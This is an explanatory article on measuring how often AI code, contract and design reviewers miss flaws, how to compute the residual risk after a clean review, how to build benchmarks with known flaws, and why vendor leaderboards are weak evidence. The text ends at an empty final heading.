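# Measuring What AI Reviewers Miss and What a Clean Review Is Worth

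## What a clean review can and cannot tell you

An AI reviewer is a language model, alone or inside a software tool, that people use to find flaws in a piece of work. A flaw is anything the review ought to catch, such as a bug in a program, a defective clause in a contract, or an error in an engineering design.

AI review is already common in software. A programmer proposes a change to a shared codebase by opening a pull request, and a reviewer comments on it before the change is merged. GitHub reported in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (March 2026) that its Copilot reviewer accounted for more than one in five code reviews on its platform. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI's reviewer was handling over 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company by October 2025.

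Lawyers and engineers have similar tools. Microsoft's *Copilot for Legal* describes an assistant that compares a contract with a playbook of approved terms, looks for broken cross-references and faulty definitions, and flags what may need attention before anyone signs. Microsoft also warns that the assistant may miss relevant clauses in long documents. *AEC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in architecture, engineering and construction, includes tasks such as reviewing a single drawing sheet and checking a project's documents against one another. Autodesk (2026) has published a sample tool that compares the curves of a road design with the relevant standards. A qualified reviewer then confirms or overrides each finding and signs off.

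Many AI reviews find nothing. GitHub's reviewer leaves no comment in 29% of cases. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that when the company ran its own reviewer on its engineers' work, the reviewer found nothing in 16% of pull requests over 1,000 lines and 69% of those under 50 lines. A clean review is one that reports no flaw, or no flaw beyond those already on its list. The residual risk is the chance that the work still has a flaw after a clean review.

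Readers can easily overestimate what a clean review shows. CodeRabbit (2026), which sells a code reviewer, posts the message "No actionable comments were generated in the recent review" and tells customers that this confirms, among other things, that "No further action is required before merging". That explanation goes beyond the result of the review to make a claim about the code, and whether the claim is true depends on how much the reviewer misses. False reassurance is having more confidence in a clean review than the residual risk warrants. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk for their own tool, because teams could start to treat a clean review "as a guarantee of safety".

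### Verdicts and lists

AI reviewers produce either a verdict, which accepts or rejects one item, or a list of the separate flaws in one document. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) had six models answer YES or NO to whether a short program met its written requirement, and *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had twelve models judge small hardware designs as correct or buggy. ContractScrub, a test of the second kind that Thomson (2026) describes, imitates lawyers' final check of an agreement before signing. Nine experienced lawyers recorded the defects already in 44 contracts and inserted more, for a total of 3,014, or about 68 per contract.

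Commercial tools often give both a list of findings and a verdict on the change. The prompt in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* asks for findings and then for an overall verdict, "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect", with a confidence score between 0 and 1. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every Copilot review since September 2026 has included an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, and administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards those required for a merge. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes a tool that posts findings but neither approves nor blocks changes. cubic's *Auto-approval* describes a setting that approves any change whose review has no findings, unless another rule prevents it.

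It is risky to treat an empty list of findings as evidence of sound work, because the list can be empty for other reasons. On GitHub, OpenAI's Codex reviewer flags only issues in the two most urgent priority classes unless the customer adds other instructions. By default, Anthropic's reviewer looks for bugs that would break production and does not flag missing test coverage. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted catching somewhat fewer flaws in return for fewer spurious comments, since programmers stop using a noisy tool. So the reviewer may have missed a flaw, found it and left it out, or never finished the review. Anthropic's tool gives every run a neutral status, even one that times out, so a script that only looks for findings could mistake a failed review for a clean one.

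### The rates behind a clean review

Four quantities describe a reviewer and the work it receives. For example, suppose a team submits 1,000 changes, 100 of them flawed, and the reviewer flags a third of the flawed changes and 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flawed changes | Sound changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reports a flaw | 33 (caught) | 90 (false alarms) | 123 |
| Clean review | 67 (missed) | 810 (rightly cleared) | 877 |
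| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain a flaw, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of flaws that the reviewer reports, here 33 of 100. The miss rate is one minus recall, or 67%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Medical writers use "sensitivity" for recall and "specificity" for one minus the false alarm rate. Farrag and Mahmud use "false acceptance" for a miss and "false rejection" for a false alarm.

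Vendors often publish a different figure, the share of the reviewer's comments that are wrong. Anthropic reports that its engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. That figure comes entirely from the top row of the table, so it leaves out the 67 flawed changes in the bottom row. A reviewer could get a perfect score by reporting only one obvious bug.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured the recall of one third. It tested nine AI review systems on 174 real pull requests, each with one known defect, and the best systems identified about a third of those defects. The pull requests may have had other defects, so this is not the share of all defects found. Every pull request was defective, so the benchmark cannot measure how often the systems raise false alarms on sound changes. The 10% false alarm rate and the prevalence in the table are assumptions.

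### Calculating residual risk

Write p for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false alarm rate. Out of N items, pN are flawed, and the reviewer misses a fraction 1 − r of them, so p(1 − r)N clean reviews hide a flaw. The other (1 − p)N items are sound, and the reviewer clears a fraction 1 − f of these, which adds (1 − p)(1 − f)N clean reviews that are right. Residual risk is the first group as a share of both:

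residual risk = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With the numbers above, this is 67 / 877, or 7.6%. Before the review, a change had a 10% chance of being flawed, so a clean review from one of the best systems in the benchmark lowers that chance by less than 2.5 percentage points. To lower it to 1% with the same false alarm rate, the reviewer would need a recall of about 92%.

The calculation assumes that a reviewer that misses the flaw reports nothing. In practice, it may miss the flaw and flag something harmless. The review is not clean, but the flaw still remains if the author addresses that comment and merges.

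Equivalently, a clean review multiplies the odds that the work is flawed by (1 − r) / (1 − f). In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the multiplier is 0.74. If a reviewer flags flawed and sound work equally often, the multiplier is 1 and its clean reviews carry no information, however many comments it writes on other changes.

Recall and false alarm rates vary widely from one task to another, and they affect a clean review in different ways. When recall is high, false alarms make clean reviews rarer but barely reduce their value. Eleven of Mahmud's twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy hardware designs, but the twelve rejected anywhere from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the buggy designs and rejected 58.8% of the correct ones, while Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% and rejected 1.8%. If those rates held when only one design in ten was buggy (in the benchmark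 it was one in two), about 0.5% of the designs GPT-4.1 cleared would be buggy, compared with 0.4% for Haiku, so a clean review from either would be worth about the same. But out of 1,000 designs, GPT-4.1 would clear only about 373 and Haiku about 887, and engineers would have to look into all the rest.

How often a clean review is right can depend more on how common mistakes are than on how good the reviewer is. The medical guide *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* describes a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Its negative results are right 89% of the time when half the patients have the condition, and 99% of the time when only 5% do. So a vendor whose clean reviews are right 99% of the time may have a good reviewer, or may have customers who make few mistakes.

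*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes an experiment at the web-hosting company Vercel in which a language model sorted changes into high and low risk, and low-risk changes could merge without human approval. The team later reverted none of the 671 changes that skipped review, and 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that people did review. The usual revert rate across the repository was 1.7%, which would mean about eleven reverts in 671 randomly chosen changes, so the model did pick out safer changes. It did so largely by type, passing styling, documentation and tests. The results don't show how many bugs the model would catch if asked to look for them, because its job was to judge how dangerous a change could be. Revert counts also leave out flaws that nobody notices.

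Other fields have older names for residual risk. Doctors call one minus the residual risk the negative predictive value. In legal document review, software sorts files into relevant and non-relevant, and people read a sample of the non-relevant files. The share of the sample that turns out to be relevant is the elusion rate, as Reveal's *Evaluate Classifier* explains. A team can estimate the residual risk of its clean code or contract reviews the same way, as long as whoever rereads the sample can find the flaws.

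### Finding most flaws and finding all of them

The formula suits verdicts, where each item is either flawed or sound. Lists of flaws are harder, because a reviewer can find most of the flaws in a document and still be wrong to imply that its list is complete. If a document has k flaws and the reviewer catches each one independently with probability r, it catches all of them with probability r^k. With a recall (r) of 0.9 and nine flaws, that is 39%. The reviewer finds 8.1 of the nine flaws on average but misses at least one in 61% of such documents.

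| Recall per flaw | 1 flaw | 3 flaws | 9 flaws | 68 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 33% | 4% | under 0.01% | practically nil |
| 0.90 | 90% | 73% | 39% | under 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 97% | 91% | 50% |

Nine flaws is a plausible number. On pull requests over 1,000 lines, Anthropic's reviewer reported 7.5 issues on average, not counting any it missed. The last column uses the average number of items per contract in ContractScrub. With that many flaws, even a reviewer that catches 99% of them would find them all only half the time. Ordinary contracts should have fewer, because the lawyers had added defects to the ones in ContractScrub.

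The same reviewer can be good at judging whether a document is flawed and bad at listing all its flaws. If each document has three flaws and the reviewer has an independent 50% chance of catching each one, it will report at least one flaw in 87.5% of the documents, and so rightly reject most of them. It will report all three in only 12.5%, so an author who fixes just the reported flaws before merging will usually leave at least one in. Buyers therefore need to know whether an advertised recall is the share of flawed documents detected or the share of individual flaws found.

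Independence is a simplifying assumption, and the true chance of a complete list can be higher or lower than r to the power k. Suppose the reviewer catches everything in half of the documents and 80% of the flaws in the other half. Its average recall is still 0.9, but with nine flaws per document it completes 57% of its lists, because the misses are concentrated in the hard documents. If instead every document has six flaws that the reviewer always catches and three that it catches 70% of the time, average recall is still 0.9, but the reviewer completes only 34% of its lists. Average recall alone therefore doesn't determine how often a list is complete, which has to be measured by counting complete lists on documents whose flaws are all known.

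Both calculations also treat recall as fixed, and research on human searchers gives reason to check that assumption. One question is whether a first find ends the search, since radiologists who spot one abnormality become more likely to miss another. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) traces this effect through fifty years of studies. Another question is whether searchers miss a target more often when such targets are rare.

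## Building a test set in which the flaws are known

Measuring recall requires an answer key that lists the flaws in each test item, and good reason to believe that the items marked sound have no flaws. Any mistake in the key distorts the measured rates. Whoever builds the test set has to choose where the flaws come from, how to verify the sound items, how to match a reviewer's findings to the key, and how many items to include.

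### Where the flaws come from

A planted flaw is one that someone inserts on purpose to see whether the reviewer finds it. Experts, such as the lawyers who built ContractScrub, can plant the flaws that worry them most and know exactly where each one is. But their time is expensive, and they can only plant mistakes they think of. This probably biases recall upwards, since mistakes that nobody thinks of are likely to be harder to find. Experts can also bias recall downwards by deliberately making flaws hard to find. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), specialists revised flawed science solutions that a model had drafted, under instructions to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert.

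Software can plant flaws with less effort, for example by swapping an operator or deleting a check in working code. Such mutations are small and local, so they tend to inflate recall. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports that the best of five models had an F1 score of 0.847 on mutated code and 0.066 on real pull requests. F1 combines recall with the share of findings that are right. Much of that gap may have other causes. The real changes were over twenty times longer, and a program had extracted their answer key from the fixes, which could include unrelated cleanup. But Mahmud also found that models missed more real bugs than mutations in the same hardware designs.

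Flaws that someone later fixed are more realistic than planted ones. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, start from a bug fix, find the earlier change that last touched the repaired lines, and ask the reviewer to review that change. They delete all later history so that the reviewer can't look up the fix. Tracing a fix back this way can identify the wrong change, so they checked 40 cases by hand and found 37 valid.

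This source also tends to inflate recall, because it lacks flaws that nobody noticed. Recall also varies with how people found the flaws. The best reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had spotted before merging and 64.2% of those that had been merged unnoticed. Pereira and colleagues warn that public fixes may be in the models' training data, which would raise recall further. Old review comments make a less complete answer key. *AACR-Bench* (2026) supplements 391 of them with comments that models wrote and people validated, but Yang and colleagues point out that this still leaves out bugs that models fail to find.

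Hidden tests, which the reviewer doesn't see, can identify flawed programs without relying on anyone's opinion. But they only detect failures on the inputs they cover, so a program with an untested defect is labeled sound in the answer key. Reporting that defect then counts as a false alarm, and overlooking it counts as correct. Selecting items by difficulty adds another bias. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 insert bugs, kept the programs that failed their tests, and then chose 325 whose bugs GPT-4 had failed to spot. This selection lowers recall, most of all for GPT-4.

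### Flaws written by a model

A language model can write varied flaws that fit the document, but these may be unusually easy for other models to detect. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues planted errors in 74 scientific papers for *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026). Gemini 3 Flash chose the passages and wrote the errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then discarded edits that looked like typos or that it could not confirm as errors from the text. One of the researchers checked 40 of the remaining errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 2 not errors and 5 ambiguous.

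Invalid errors make recall look too low, because a good reviewer has no reason to report them. The best system caught 71.6% of the planted errors. If the sample of 40 is typical and the system caught only valid errors, its recall on those was about 87%.

The opposite bias is harder to check. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the models that wrote and verified the errors may tend to notice the same mistakes as the models under test. The verification step could make this worse, because an error too subtle for Claude to confirm never enters the test. The manual audit suggests that most of the errors are real, but it can't show that they resemble the ones people make.

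The evidence on whether models do better on tests written by their own family is mixed. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models write and answer questions in mathematics and language understanding. The models generally did better on their own tests, mostly because a model that put a wrong answer in the key tended to repeat the mistake when it took the test. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports no such advantage for any of four model families on tests of spotting anomalies in text. In *HalluPeer* (2026), detectors trained on false statements that one model had planted in peer reviews did about as well on statements planted by two other models.

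Checking the answer key independently probably matters more than which model wrote the flaws. There is little evidence so far on whether model-written flaws are easier for models to find than human-written ones. One *HalluPeer* detector found all 20 genuine false statements in a set of real reviews, but that result is compatible with a true recall as low as 84%.

Test builders can also directly control how hard the flaws are to find. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, had models plant subtle, clear and blatant errors in 30 scientific papers, and almost every reviewer they tested caught more of the blatant ones. A single recall figure therefore depends on the mix of severities in the test set.

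### Certifying the sound items

Farrag shows how much the sound items matter. The study repeated an experiment by Jin and Chen, who had found that models reject many more correct programs when asked to explain and fix the code than when asked only for a verdict. Farrag gave both prompts to six models from six companies: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, GLM 5.3 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Flash. The models reviewed short Python programs from the original study and Java versions of some of them. Each task had a written requirement, a supposedly correct program and at least one buggy one.

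Before scoring the answers, Farrag checked the labels. The largest of the three benchmarks, Mostly Basic Programming Problems, had 533 pairs of correct and buggy programs. Its released test code defined assertions but never called them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. Once Farrag called the assertions, no buggy program passed and 26 of the 533 "correct" entries failed. The 533 pairs covered only 91 distinct requirements, so one bad "correct" program could count against a reviewer several times. More than half of the distinct buggy programs did not compile, mostly because of broken indentation, which the prompts told reviewers to ignore.

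Farrag removed duplicates and programs whose labels failed the audit, using stronger tests where they existed. That left 424 programs labeled correct and 612 labeled buggy. Farrag then examined the programs labeled correct that models had rejected, ran further inputs that the requirements allowed, and found that 79 of the 424 were defective. In 29 of those 79, the only defect appeared at a numeric limit, such as an integer too large for Java to store.

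The table shows the rates under each set of labels.

| Labels | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, explain and fix | Misses, verdict only | Misses, explain and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 14.9% | 20.3% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| After the audit | 10.6% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| After removing the 79 | 3.7% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Labeling errors explain only part of the drop from the first row to the second, because the first row covers only Python and averages the results differently. Of the released "buggy" programs, 28 were correct apart from their indentation, so a model that followed the prompt and accepted them was marked as having missed a bug. The last two rows are scores for the same answers, except for a few programs that Farrag reinstated.

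Correct labels also changed the practical conclusion. Farrag had decided in advance that a rise of five percentage points in false alarms would justify switching prompts. On the audited labels, asking for an explanation and fix raised false alarms by 5.4 points, with a 95% interval of 4.0 to 6.7. Without the 79 defective programs, the rise was 2.2 points (1.1 to 3.2), below the threshold. About two-thirds of the extra rejections were of programs with real defects.

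The low miss rates in the table don't include the 79 defective programs, because Farrag removed them from the correct set without adding them to the buggy set. The published rates allow a rough estimate of how often the models missed these defects. Six models gave about 474 verdicts on the 79 programs under each prompt. The drop in rejections after the correction suggests that the models rejected these programs about 190 times when asked only for a verdict and 285 times when asked to explain and fix. They therefore missed around 60% and 40% of these defects, respectively, compared with about 1% of the bugs in the answer key. The true miss rate for such defects is probably higher still, since Farrag searched mainly among programs that at least one model had rejected. That search may also make the corrected false alarm rates slightly too low.

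Documents that nobody can run need a different check. Zubeldia and colleagues kept an unaltered copy of each paper. Because a published paper can have errors of its own, they sorted complaints about the unaltered copies into confirmed issues, false alarms and ambiguous cases. Experts can also disagree with the official answers. In one part of *FindTheFlaws*, neither of two clinicians chose the official answer to 97 of 319 medical questions, and Recchia and colleagues left those questions out of their results.

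### Pairing each flawed item with a sound version

A reviewer can get high recall by flagging almost everything. In *MultiVer*, Rajan (2026) tested a security reviewer made of four specialised AI agents on 100 vulnerable Python samples and 102 fixed ones. The system flagged a sample if either its security agent or its correctness agent flagged it. It caught 82.7% of the vulnerable samples, which Rajan presents as better than a model trained specifically for the task, but it also flagged 85.0% of the fixed ones.

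If 10% of the code were vulnerable, then by the formula for residual risk, 11.4% of the code that this system cleared would be vulnerable. With about 100 samples of each kind, a difference that small could be chance, so it is sensible to conclude that the system's clean reviews carry no information. Changing the threshold didn't help. When Rajan combined the agents' verdicts by weighted vote, the system flagged 37.7% of the vulnerable samples and 35.3% of the fixed ones. The model often responded to a dangerous operation, such as fetching a web address, whether or not the code had a check that made it safe.

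Matched pairs reveal this because the two versions differ little except for the flaw. They are also harder to review than everyday work, because code that has just had a vulnerability fixed looks more suspicious than most sound code. The false alarm rate on pairs may therefore overstate the rate on ordinary changes, so a test set also needs some ordinary sound items.

### Matching findings to known flaws

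Reviewers write free text, so scoring them requires deciding whether each comment describes a known flaw. Location alone is too lenient a test, because a comment can point to the right line and give the wrong reason. Nguyen and colleagues require the passage quoted in the comment to overlap with the planted error by at least 75%. A model then rates from 1 to 5 how closely the explanation matches the error, and a score of 3 or more counts as a match. In a check on 58 errors, moving the overlap threshold anywhere between 60% and 90% changed the number detected by at most one.

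Models used as judges need checking too. Yang and colleagues took a majority vote of three models from different companies. They compared the votes with their own judgements on 40 reviews and found agreement of 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among the judges is weaker evidence, since the models can make the same mistake. Pereira and colleagues found that some judges are more lenient than others, so recall figures from different judges aren't comparable.

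A verdict can also be right for the wrong reason, so Recchia and colleagues score whether a model rejects a flawed solution separately from whether it finds the actual error. For short programs, the difference may be small. In Farrag's study, model judges found that 99.5% of the explanations for correct rejections of buggy programs identified the planted bug. In a long contract, a reviewer has many more chances to object to the wrong thing.

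### How many items are needed

If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 flaws, its measured recall is 70%, with a 95% interval of 56% to 81%. At the same recall, the interval narrows to 60% to 78% with 100 flaws and 65% to 74% with 400. Each category of flaw needs enough items to measure recall in that category. Zubeldia and colleagues measured their own system's overall recall to within about 6 points on 177 errors, but its recall on the 45 citation errors only to within 13 points.

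Showing that a miss rate is very low takes more test items. Farrag also tested a coding agent that accepted none of 157 buggy programs, but that result is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 2.4%. To bring that limit below 1%, the agent would have to review about 380 buggy programs without a miss.

These figures assume that flaws are detected independently, but a reviewer that finds one flaw in a document is often more likely to find the others. If each document has m flaws and the correlation between detections in the same document is c, the effective number of flaws is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)c. With ten flaws per document and a correlation of 0.1, 400 flaws give about as much information as 210 independent ones. Nguyen and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole papers when they calculate intervals.

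### Why vendor leaderboards are weak evidence

Companies that sell AI reviewers publish many of the public comparisons of these tools. Jai (2026), in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, surveyed these comparisons for DeepSource, itself a vendor, and found that every company that had published a benchmark ranked first in its own.

The measured performance of one product, Greptile, depends heavily on who scores it. Greptile's *AI Code Review Evaluation (2025)* used 50 pull requests, each with one known bug, and reported that Greptile caught 41 of them, or 82%. *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on real-world PRs*, by its competitor Augment Code, describes how Augment Code later added missing flaws to the answer key, partly by checking it against the tools' own output. Augment Code then reported a recall of 45% for Greptile and 55% for its own product, which came first.

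Tenki, another vendor, rescored the comments that Greptile had posted in the original test. Elsayed (2026), in *How we benchmark AI code reviewers*, reports that Greptile found at least one known bug in 31 of the 50 pull requests, and 44 of the 122 known bugs overall, or 36%. Tenki's own product found the most bugs, 84. Tenki gave credit for any known bug in a pull request but still counted ten fewer successes than Greptile had, so the two companies must have judged the same comments differently. The further drop to 36% comes from counting bugs instead of pull requests.

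The leaderboards also overlap. According to Qodo's *AI Code Review Benchmarks*, the tests by Greptile, Augment Code and the independent company Martian all descend from the same 50 pull requests. Entelligence's *The 2026 AI Code Review Benchmark* (2026) relies on an answer key written by three language models, so tools aren't penalized for missing flaws that those models overlooked. Buyers can use vendor results to make a shortlist, but they should base the final choice on their own test set.

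### Checklist

1. Define what counts as a flaw, and how severe each kind is, before collecting items.
2. Use more than one source of flaws, including real ones fixed later, and report recall separately for each source.
3. Prefer private or recent items, and remove anything that would reveal the later fix.
4. Pair flawed items with sound versions, and add ordinary sound items.
5. Run the tests on a program known to be broken and make sure that they fail.
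6. Remove duplicates, and count distinct items.
7. Recheck every "sound" item that a reviewer rejects and a random sample of those that every reviewer accepts. Move any that turn out to be defective to the flawed set, and rescore.
8. Write the matching rule in advance, hide the reviewers' names from the judges, and compare a sample of matches with human judgement.
9. Have someone inspect comments that match nothing in the key before counting them as false alarms.
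10. Work out the width of the interval before running the test, treating flaws in the same document as related.
11. Keep some items unpublished, and never use them to tune the reviewer.

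## How much is missed in code review

Published miss rates for AI code reviewers range from about 1% to more than 90%. The lowest rates come from tests on short functions, such as Farrag's study. On real changes to large codebases, the best system in each of four recent tests missed between 37% and 66% of the known flaws.

### Bugs that had already passed human review

The 174 defects in *CR-Bench-v2* are bugs that people merged. They come from SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports and fixes from open-source Python projects. Pereira and colleagues traced each fix back to the pull request that had last changed the faulty lines, and kept the bug only if they found exactly one such pull request. They also used a language model to filter out fixes that did not repair an earlier mistake.

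Eight of the nine systems combined one of four models with one of two procedures. In the single-pass procedure, the model read the pull request's title, description and changed lines, and listed the problems it found. Reflexion, the other procedure, began the same way, but the model was then told to reread the change and its own review and find what it had missed. Neither procedure let the model run code or open other files. The ninth system was Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google.

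Three language models judged every comment. The table gives the average of their scores.

| System | Defects detected, single pass | Defects detected, Reflexion | Useful comments, single pass | Useful comments, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% | 86.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.4% | 33.7% | 69.0% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% | 53.3% | 61.2% |
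| Gemini Code Assist (one setup) | 8.1% | – | 78.0% | – |

With 174 defects, the best scores are uncertain by about seven percentage points either way, so the top two systems are effectively tied. Both did better on more serious defects. With Reflexion, GPT-5.2 detected 46% of the high-severity defects and 27% of the medium-severity ones, and GPT-5-mini detected 49% and 26%. The two smaller models showed no clear difference between the two severities.

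The miss rates may be somewhat too high, because this tracing method can pick the wrong pull request. It may have done so in one of the paper's examples. The known bug is in Django's code for deleting database indexes, but a comment on the same pull request describes new set and dictionary syntax throughout, which suggests that the pull request was a general cleanup.

GPT-5.2 with Reflexion found about 57 of the known defects and wrote about 1,600 comments, or nine per pull request. A developer would have to read 28 comments for each known defect found, although the judges rated most of the others useful. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which reported an earlier version of the benchmark, concluded that pushing a reviewer to find more bugs produces more noise. In the second version, which had more models and more judges, the share of useful comments rose along with detection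 for all four models.

The Linux kernel provides a larger test on bugs of the same kind. When kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a "Fixes:" line that names the change that caused it. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) announced a reviewer that covers all patches sent to the main kernel mailing list. Its documentation, *sashiko 0.2.5* (Linux Foundation), reports that Sashiko, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 53.6% of the bugs behind the last 1,000 such fixes. It missed the other 46%, with a sampling error of about three points.

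Sashiko had several advantages over the systems in *CR-Bench-v2*. It can read related commits and whole files, and its instructions are written for the kernel. Seven stages examine a patch for different kinds of problem, such as locking errors or memory leaks, and later stages merge and challenge the findings. The setup seems to matter a lot. In *Re: Introduce Sashiko*, Stoakes (2026) quotes Gushchin as saying that better models, prompts and procedures had raised the detection rate from the low 30s a couple of months earlier. Gushchin also points out that nobody could find some of these bugs by reading the code. However, the project scored its own tool's results.

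The result suggests that Sashiko could have caught about half of the known bugs that human reviewers missed, which is what a team needs to know before adding an AI reviewer to its human ones. The documentation calls this "in some sense" better than human reviewers, since they missed every bug in the test. But the test guarantees them a score of zero, because it leaves out the bugs they caught before merging, which never needed a "Fixes:" line.

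### What useful comments leave out

Pereira and colleagues found that 78.0% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, but that it detected only 8.1% of the known defects. They counted a comment as useful if it identified the known defect or made another valid point. Like the error rates that vendors publish, the usefulness rate leaves out missed defects, because they produce no comment.

Gemini found about 14 of the 174 defects. Adding a hundred sound suggestions about edge cases would have raised its usefulness rate, but it would still have missed about 160 defects. A buyer who chose by usefulness rate would prefer Gemini to GPT-5-mini with Reflexion, which had a lower rate of 72.6% but found four times as many defects.

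Usefulness can be a misleading substitute for detection. The two mostly rose together among eight of the systems tested, because stronger models did better on both, but the only commercial product did not follow that pattern.

The judges disagreed far more about usefulness than about detection rates. DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 58% of Gemini's comments useful and GPT-5.4 rated 98% useful, while all three judges put Gemini's detection rate between 7.5% and 8.6%. Three developers who sorted 60 comments into hits, valid suggestions and noise also disagreed, with pairs of them agreeing on between 48% and 75% of the comments.

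Kernel developers have had a similar argument about Sashiko. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), Andrew Morton, who wants to make the tool mandatory for memory-management patches, pointed to a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes replied that this figure counts reviews, so the share of comments that are right must be lower. For example, if each review has five comments, and 60% of reviews have exactly one comment about a real bug while the rest have none, only 12% of the comments identify a bug. Neither percentage measures recall, so the 60% is not comparable to the 53.6% from the other test, although the two numbers are close.

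Based on limited manual checks, the Linux Foundation puts Sashiko's false positive rate "well within 20% range" and says most of the false positives are debatable. Stoakes found Sashiko noisier than a related set of prompts running on Claude, but still planned to fix bugs it had reported in his own patches. In *False positive identification rate*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, a reader replying to Paf (2026) argued that a convincing but wrong comment could lead a developer to introduce a new bug. A test that measures only recall would not detect this risk.

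### Vulnerabilities that reviewers passed in silence

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested security reviewers on vulnerabilities that outside researchers, hired penetration testers and engineers had found in production code at their own company, Airbnb. A model proposed which pull request had introduced each vulnerability, and one of the paper's authors confirmed it by hand, which left 40 pull requests.

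Three models reviewed them using Airbnb's production prompt. The models could read files, list directories and search for file names. GPT-5.5 then compared their findings with the original vulnerability report and judged whether acting on the findings would have largely fixed the problem.

GPT-5.5 missed 47.5% of the vulnerabilities, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 67.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 missed 82.5%. Because there were only 40 cases, GPT-5.5's true miss rate could be anywhere from 33% to 63%. Only its lead over Opus is too large to attribute to chance, and GPT-5.5 may have benefited from judging its own findings.

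Most of these misses were clean reviews, meaning the model reported nothing. Clean reviews made up 74% of the misses for GPT-5.5 and for Sonnet, and 90% for Opus. Out of 40 vulnerable changes, roughly 14 got a clean review from GPT-5.5, 20 from Sonnet and 28 from Opus.

The prompt may be part of the reason. It instructed the models to report only problems the change introduced, to leave out findings below 70% confidence, and to prefer missing a theoretical issue to adding noise. A model following these instructions could leave out a possible flaw because it could not confirm it.

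Opus also often did little checking. It made fewer than five tool calls in 21 of the 31 cases that the researchers counted as misses, and it used no tools on 12 of the 40 pull requests. Those 12 were mostly tiny changes, such as a one-line parameter edit or a new feature flag. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri note that authorization flaws often enter through changes like these, so the small size of a change is a poor reason to trust a clean security review.

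In a second test, the models searched code as it stood just before each of 49 vulnerabilities was fixed. The models were told to do a full audit, and they made about twice as many tool calls. Sonnet missed 29%, GPT-5.5 39% and Opus 63%. Finding an old vulnerability in a large codebase is probably harder than these results suggest, because the models started with a list of files, apparently those the fix later changed.

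In the cases Sonnet missed in this second test, it usually reported other problems, with an average of five per case. Many of those may have been real. The study did not measure false alarms in either test, because a finding that matched no known vulnerability could still be correct.

### Flaws that people had noticed

MCR-Bench, introduced in *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), measures how well models find the flaws that human reviewers raise. It is built from 2,269 review tasks on merged pull requests in five programming languages, each with at least two rounds of comments and revisions. A model extracted the flaws from the discussion, and developers checked them. About two-thirds of the flaws concern maintainability, such as naming, documentation, code structure and missing tests, and the rest concern how the software behaves. The researchers removed pull requests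 they could trace to a later bug, so the benchmark lacks the kind of flaw that makes up *CR-Bench-v2* and Sashiko's test.

Of seven models, Claude Haiku 4.5 missed the fewest flaws, 37%, and Qwen3 Max missed the most, 66%. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's findings, 42% matched nothing in the answer key. Some unmatched findings may be real flaws that no human reviewer mentioned. The miss rates may be too low, because the models also read the discussion so far, in which a person may already have described the flaw.

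Haiku's miss rate rose from 37% to 73% when Zheng and colleagues ran it inside PR-Agent, an open-source review tool. PR-Agent was designed for a single review, so the researchers had to adapt it for several rounds. Even so, a buyer can't assume that a product will match the published recall of the model inside it.

Haiku's F1 score also fell as reviews went on, from 0.65 in the second round to 0.52 in the eighth. GPT-5.2 scored between 0.50 and 0.62, with no steady decline.

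In 25% of the misses in the study, the model stopped mentioning a flaw that nobody had fixed. In 15%, it mistook a partial fix for a complete one, and in 6.5% it accepted the developer's word without checking the code properly. These causes account for nearly half of the misses, and all of them can produce a clean review late in the process. A team should therefore keep its own list of open findings and check each one against the code, instead of relying on a later review to raise them again.

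### Why the miss rates differ so widely

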